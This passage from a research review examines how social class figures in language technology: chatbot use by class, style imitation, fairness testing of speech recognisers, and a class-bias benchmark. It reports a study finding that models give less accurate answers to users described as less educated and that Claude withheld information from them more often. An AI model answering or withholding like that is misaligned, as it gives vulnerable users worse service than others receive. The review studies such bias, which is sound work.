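The prompts also differed in length, averaging 27.0 words for the low class, 22.3 for the middle and 18.4 for the upper. Only the difference between low and upper was significant. Bassignana and colleagues speculate that upper-class people need fewer words because they have larger vocabularies, but they found no significant difference in vocabulary diversity between the classes.

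The researchers also scored how concrete the words were, from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), and the averages were 2.66, 2.63 and 2.57. The upper class differed significantly from the other two, which the researchers take as support for Bernstein's theory. But the difference is less than a tenth of a point and may come from the subjects people asked about. Several groups of upper-class prompts concerned inclusivity or good communication, which are hard to discuss in concrete words.

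According to the abstract, people of lower SES also treat chatbots as if they were human more often, saying "hello" and "thank you". These expressions appeared in 6.3% of prompts from lower-class users, 5.1% of those from middle-class users and 4.3% of those from upper-class users. According to the body of the paper, these differences were not statistically significant.

To test how well wording alone reveals class, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the words in each prompt. It reached a macro-F1 of 39.25 out of 100, compared with 25.02 for always guessing the most common class. The words therefore carry some information about class, but the prompts are far from the "easily distinguishable" ones the researchers had expected. The score may also be too high, because many participants supplied several prompts and the paper describes only a random split between training and test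 data. If prompts from one person ended up in both, the classifier could have learned that person's interests rather than anything about class.

The survey did not measure the quality of the chatbots' answers, so it cannot show whether low-class participants used chatbots less because they benefited less from them.

### Imitating how people write

Chatbots also write on people's behalf, and a post that doesn't sound like the user may be of little use even if every fact is right. In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,677 Reddit posts and the captions of 1,094 YouTube videos. They gave GPT-5 and three smaller models (Gemma, Mistral and Qwen) the first 25 words of each text and had them write the rest. They then compared the results with the originals on 94 features of style, such as word length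 and pronoun frequency.

The models adapted only slightly to the style of the opening words. When the prompt also stated the writer's class, they adapted more but often produced a caricature. When imitating lower-class writers, all four models used shorter words than the real writers did, and when imitating upper-class writers, they used longer ones. Mistral and Qwen also wrote longer posts as upper-class writers than as lower-class writers, although real upper-class posts were shorter.

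Bassignana and colleagues guessed the "real" class of these writers from the subject of their posts. They searched for lower-class writers under topics such as poverty, benefits and frugality, and for upper-class ones under hobbies such as golf and sailing. They argue that features of style do not depend on subject matter, but this is hard to accept for some of the features. A person asking for help with debts will write about herself and about when the bills are due, so she will use more first-person pronouns and time expressions, which the study treats as typical of lower-class style. The researchers checked their labels with several readability formulas, and the difference was in the expected direction but tiny. On the Flesch-Kincaid scale, for example, the lower-class posts scored 7.04 US school grades and the upper-class posts 7.18.

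The abstract also reports that models "tend to emulate the style of upper SES more effectively". The evidence for this is a small additional test of Gemma alone, using only Reddit posts, in which the researchers varied the length of the opening from 20 to 80 words. At 80 words, Gemma's style was closer to the original for upper-class posts than for lower-class ones. The researchers call this test preliminary, and it provides no evidence about GPT-5.

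### Whether chatbots give some users worse answers

The most direct evidence of worse answers concerns education, one component of SES. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2024) gave language models short biographies of the users supposedly asking the questions. All the models did somewhat worse for users described as less educated or less proficient in English, and Claude withheld information from less educated users more often. Among users from outside the United States, the drop was much smaller for those with more formal education.

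The researchers suggest that training on human ratings may be partly responsible. People who know little about a subject may give higher ratings to answers that confirm what they already believe, and models trained on those ratings may learn to give such people less accurate answers.

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, found much less cause for concern when they replaced the biographies with real conversations. They used two collections of chats whose participants had reported their education and other characteristics. They added questions about salaries, state benefits, medicine, law and politics to the end of each chat and compared the answers of three models, from Meta, Google and Alibaba.

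When the models' salary recommendations differed significantly between groups, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Such groups received different answers to at most two out of 50 yes-or-no questions. Education was among the characteristics that made the least difference. Recommended salaries varied far more between individual conversations, by as much as $20,000.

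Both studies can be right. Poole-Dayan and colleagues told the models how educated the user was, while Neplenbroek and colleagues left the models to work it out, which seems to be difficult. When they asked Kimi K2.6, a larger model, to judge users' education from a conversation, it scored 33.0, about the same as random guessing (33.3) and well below always choosing the most common answer (59.7). A chatbot that keeps a record of its users' schooling or jobs would be closer to the situation that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested. The studies also measured different outcomes. Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured whether answers were true, while Neplenbroek and colleagues measured which way the advice leaned, and advice that leans the same way for all users may still be wrong.

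The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's characteristics did. Meta's Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budgets or job hunting. Class could therefore affect advice through the topics users raise, even if the model does not infer anyone's class. In the 2025 survey, holiday plans were typical of upper-class participants' prompts, while low-class participants asked how to save money or reduce their debts.

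The size of such an effect is unknown. Neither collection of chats recorded income or class. In the collection that produced the luxury-travel result, the organisers supplied the opening line for about three-quarters of the conversations, so most participants had little chance to bring up their own money troubles.

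## How to include class in fairness testing

Curry and colleagues want researchers to record the class of the people whose language they use, and to compare how well software works for each class. They base this on evidence that class shapes how people talk. If a tool works less well for some sociolects, the people who speak them get worse service. Such a tool also spreads a single standard of speech, which Curry and colleagues identify as that of white, middle-class English speakers. In their view "technology should adapt to humans" rather than the reverse, and developers can't adapt a tool without knowing whom it serves badly.

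Class affects speech, and that is reason enough, even without the results of *Classist Tools*, to test whether it affects how well software works, as researchers already do for race and gender. The claim about a single standard is more speculative. The paper mentions a proposal to build Gramformer, one of the grammar correctors it tested, into messaging apps, where few people need to write formally. But it did not study whether using such tools changes how people write.

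In its conclusion, "Classist Tools" also asks researchers to "actively incorporate social class as a variable in NLP systems". This could mean labelling test data by class or building software that takes the user's class into account. Labelling test data is safer, because models told about a person's class or education may respond with caricatures, as Bassignana and colleagues found, or give worse answers, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues found.

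People can change register. Someone who says "skag" to a friend may say "heroin" to a doctor, and could do the same for a chatbot. Curry and colleagues accept that this may reduce the harm, but they think speakers should not have to make the effort. That is a value judgement, but adapting is also difficult in practice, because an accent is harder to change than a word. Pronunciation seems to explain much of the racial gap that Koenecke and colleagues found. Register also matters when designing a test, because if volunteers speak carefully to avoid being misunderstood by the software, the error rates will not reflect that effort.

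Curry and colleagues also worry about profiling. If research shows that certain words or sounds go with low income, a lender could use them to guess an applicant's class. Curry and colleagues avoided this risk by using fictional characters, and they ask that future studies obtain the speakers' consent. Consent protects the volunteers but not other people who talk like them. A fairness test can limit the danger because it needs class labels only for its volunteers and never has to guess a customer's class. *Impoverished Language Technology*, a companion survey of earlier research (Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy, 2024), nevertheless calls for new tools that identify class distinctions in text, which would make profiling easier.

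Class categories also differ between societies, and both papers warn that Western ones may not apply elsewhere. In India, caste also ranks people. Almost two-thirds of the speakers in *VAANI*, the Indian speech project, described themselves as lower-middle, middle or upper-middle class, and dividing speakers into lower, middle and upper could put all of them in one group. Researchers therefore need to choose categories for each country, and should not assume that the "lower class" in one is comparable with the "lower class" in another. This makes international comparisons difficult, but researchers can still test for class differences within one country.

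### How often researchers measure class

For their survey, Cercas Curry and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, the main online archive of NLP research, for terms such as "social class", "caste" and "income". They got 78 hits, many of which mentioned class only in passing. They removed those, and give the number of remaining papers as 20 in one sentence but as 21 in the next sentence and in their table.

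Most of these papers relied on one or two proxies for class. Nine used income, five used education (always together with income), and one used restaurant prices. Only eight measured individuals. Most of the others used figures for a country, an area or a group, which tell us little about any one speaker.

The survey's abstract states that most of the papers did nothing with class beyond collecting information about annotators, the people who label data. The body of the survey contradicts this. Four papers concerned poorer countries or regions, three collected information about class without using it, and the rest modelled how language varies with socioeconomic status, for example by predicting the incomes of Twitter users. None of them tested whether software works equally well for each class. Curry and colleagues believed that *Classist Tools* was the first study to do so.

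The search could also have missed work outside the one archive it covered, as well as datasets that, like Fair-Speech, list income under another name.

By 2026, practice had changed somewhat. Ginjala and colleagues gave error rates by self-reported SES, though only in an appendix, and the *VAANI* team collected SES data on a very large scale. But researchers had not settled on a common measure. Bassignana and colleagues acknowledged that their 2026 study of online writing relied on proxies, as previous work had, and left out the middle class.

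The evidence on how researchers describe their annotators is better. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract these descriptions from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The table shows the share of annotation tasks for which the papers reported each annotator characteristic.

| Characteristic | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
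| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% |

The education figures are inflated because the model was instructed to count education as reported whenever the annotators were experts. Excluding those tasks leaves about 3% in the earlier period and 10% in the later one.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues do not include class, income or occupation in their 26 categories, so their work does not show how often papers reported class. They also leave these out of the characteristics they recommend reporting for subjective tasks, such as labelling hate speech. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman had already asked researchers in 2018 to state the socioeconomic status of both speakers and annotators, although Cercas Curry and colleagues note that Bender and Friedman did not propose a standard way to measure it.

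### Ways to measure class

The usual objective measures are education, income and occupation. The American Psychological Association recommends asking about all three, about family size and relationships, and about how people see their own status. Cercas Curry and colleagues count at least four questions, some intrusive. Researchers must combine the answers, but the paper gives no formula, and the answers can conflict. For example, a plumber may earn more than a lecturer, and a homemaker without an income may be married to a surgeon.

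Income is the hardest indicator of class to ask about. *Measuring SES-related traits relating to technology usage* (Chikezie, Chenpaiseng et al., 2025) notes that many people refuse to disclose their income and that many companies won't ask for it because of the privacy liability. Questions about possessions such as refrigerators are less sensitive, but what counts as a luxury depends on the country.

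The MacArthur scale needs only one question. *Turning their backs on the ‘ladder of success’?* gives the English wording, in which the people at the top of the ladder "have the most money, the most education and the best jobs", and those at the bottom have the least money and education, and the worst jobs or none. Respondents mark the rung where they think they stand. They can compare themselves with their whole country or with their own community, so researchers need to specify which. The owner of the only shop in a poor village might choose rung 9 for the village and rung 4 for the country.

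People also tend to compare themselves with their peers and place themselves near the middle. In the 2025 survey of chatbot users, Bassignana and colleagues had to recruit another 380 people from the low and upper classes because most people in the first round were middle-class.

Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend the following, in order of preference:

1. When recruiting people for a study, try to take objective measures of their SES.
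2. Otherwise, at least ask them to place themselves on the MacArthur scale.
3. For social media posts, where individual information is rarely available, describe the platform's users in general. (Profiles that mention a job tend to mention a prestigious one.)
4. If none of this is possible, use a proxy, such as education or the prestige of the person's university.

Objective measures may not always be the best first choice. According to the survey, it is an open question whether objective or subjective class better predicts how people use language. A study that collected both could help answer it, and adding the ladder to a questionnaire takes almost no effort.

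As another option, Chikezie and colleagues developed a questionnaire on subjective SES that avoids income and country-specific questions, and a second one on traits that affect how people use software, such as confidence with technology and access to reliable internet. They tested both at two universities, with 464 and 522 responses. The second questionnaire could help explain a gap in performance, since a voice assistant may fail a poor user because of her accent or her old phone.

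### A worked example

The speakers and numbers in this example are invented. Researchers want to know whether a speech recogniser makes more mistakes for lower-class people. They recruit white adults who grew up in Leeds, so that race and region are the same for everyone. Each volunteer chooses a rung on the MacArthur scale, and the researchers group the rungs as the 2025 chatbot survey did (1 to 3, 4 to 7 and 8 to 10).

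All the speakers use the same microphone in the same quiet room. They read the same passage aloud, then describe a memorable journey for as long as they like. Transcribers who do not know the speakers' class write down exactly what each person said, following one set of spelling rules.

In the reading task, everyone reads the same words, so a gap must come from how people speak. In the free description, vocabulary and grammar also vary, as they do in ordinary use. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* advises researchers to choose between such designs deliberately, because a test with identical texts misses any effect of wording. The table gives the results for the free descriptions.

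| Speaker | Rung | Group | Words | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Low | 400 | 32 | 8% |
| B | 3 | Low | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| C | 3 | Low | 3,200 | 576 | 18% |
| D | 5 | Middle | 1,000 | 90 | 9% |
| E | 5 | Middle | 1,500 | 180 | 12% |
| F | 6 | Middle | 1,500 | 225 | 15% |
| G | 8 | Upper | 3,200 | 256 | 8% |
| H | 8 | Upper | 400 | 48 | 12% |
| I | 9 | Upper | 400 | 64 | 16% |

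If the researchers pool all the sentences in a group, they get:

- Low: (32 + 40 + 576) ÷ 4,000 = 16.2%
- Middle: (90 + 180 + 225) ÷ 4,000 = 12.4%
- Upper: (256 + 48 + 64) ÷ 4,000 = 9.2%

The apparent class gap disappears if they average the speakers' own error rates, which gives 12% for every group. The gap comes mostly from C and G, who talked far more than the others in their groups. The software happens to make many errors on C and few on G.

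Region can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the researchers add Glasgow, and the recogniser has a WER of 10% for everyone from Leeds and 20% for everyone from Glasgow, whatever their class. If 30 of the 40 lower-class speakers and 10 of the 40 upper-class speakers come from Glasgow, the average WER is 17.5% for the lower class and 12.5% for the upper class. The gap disappears when the researchers compare the classes within each city. The same applies to race, so a study with several ethnic groups should compare classes within each group.

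With more speakers and more characteristics, a regression can make these adjustments together. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, proposed the method that Veliche and colleagues later used on Fair-Speech. In simplified form:

log(expected errors) = log(number of words) + group effect + speaker effect + effects of other characteristics

The speaker effect accounts for some people being harder to understand than others for reasons unrelated to their group. Without it, the regression would wrongly treat one person's sentences as independent, just as a t-test would treat lines from one series.

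Liu and colleagues tested the regression on simulated data in which two groups had the same true error rate. A sound test should find a significant difference about 5% of the time. With 100 speakers per group and large differences between individuals, pooling the sentences produced a significant difference 42.6% of the time, and the regression 5.2%. In another simulation, a characteristic that raised errors was present in 90% of one group's sentences and 10% of the other's. Pooling produced a false difference 83.3% of the time, and a regression that included the characteristic did so 5.1% of the time.

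They found the same problem in LibriSpeech, a widely used collection of recordings. When they pooled the recordings, one test set had significantly fewer errors for men than for women, and the other had significantly more. Neither result was significant once they allowed for differences between individual speakers.

Nine speakers are far too few for a real test. *Responsible Benchmarking* gives a formula for the number needed in each group:

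n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² ÷ δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the speakers' error rates, and δ is the gap that the researchers want to detect. z₁ and z₂ depend on how much risk they accept of finding a gap that isn't there or missing one that is. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. If σ is 15 percentage points, each group needs about 35 speakers to detect a gap of 10 points, and about 141 to detect a gap of 5. More sentences from the same speakers would help only a little.

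Recording everyone with the same microphone in the same room helps isolate the effect of speech, but it also removes the noise that may put poorer users at a disadvantage every day. According to *Responsible Benchmarking*, the low-SES speakers in Fair-Speech are more likely to have noisy recordings. The researchers could therefore repeat the test with people's own phones at home and report the two results separately.

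### Prejudice in what models write

A fairness test like this measures how well software works for lower-class people, not what a language model writes about them. A chatbot could answer a cleaner's questions perfectly and still recommend a wealthier applicant over her for a job.

To study this kind of prejudice, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at the company Enkrypt AI wrote 40 questions for *SocioEval* that force a choice between people of two classes. One question is who should get a job dealing with clients, based only on first impressions of the candidates' clothes. The researchers filled in each question with every pairing of working, middle, upper-middle and upper class, and gave the resulting 240 prompts to 13 models from 2025. Two annotators judged each answer.

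The share of answers judged biased ranged from 0.42% for Claude Haiku 4.5 (one answer in 240) to 33.75% for Mistral Small. It also varied by theme, from 0.26% for crime to 25.13% for lifestyle, which covers subjects such as clothing and diet.

An answer counts as biased if it chooses either person without questioning the premise, so a model that always chose the working-class applicant would also have a high bias rate. Because the prompts ask for a direct choice, the bias rate partly reflects how often a model refuses to answer. Anthropic's models refused more than 80% of the time and had the lowest bias rates, while Mistral's refused less than 20% of the time and had the highest.

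Kumar and colleagues' numbers do not support their conclusion that bias is greatest between distant classes. The highest rate, 18.92%, was for upper against upper-middle class, which are adjacent, while the rate for upper against working class was only 10.58%. To measure prejudice against poor people, the researchers would need to report how often each model favoured the richer person, separately for questions that assign a benefit and questions that assign blame.

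Prejudice can also affect people who never mention their class. Kumar and colleagues cite research by Valentin Hofmann and others in which language models made biased decisions about people based on their dialect. A test for class could give a model the same job application in two sociolects and compare its recommendations.
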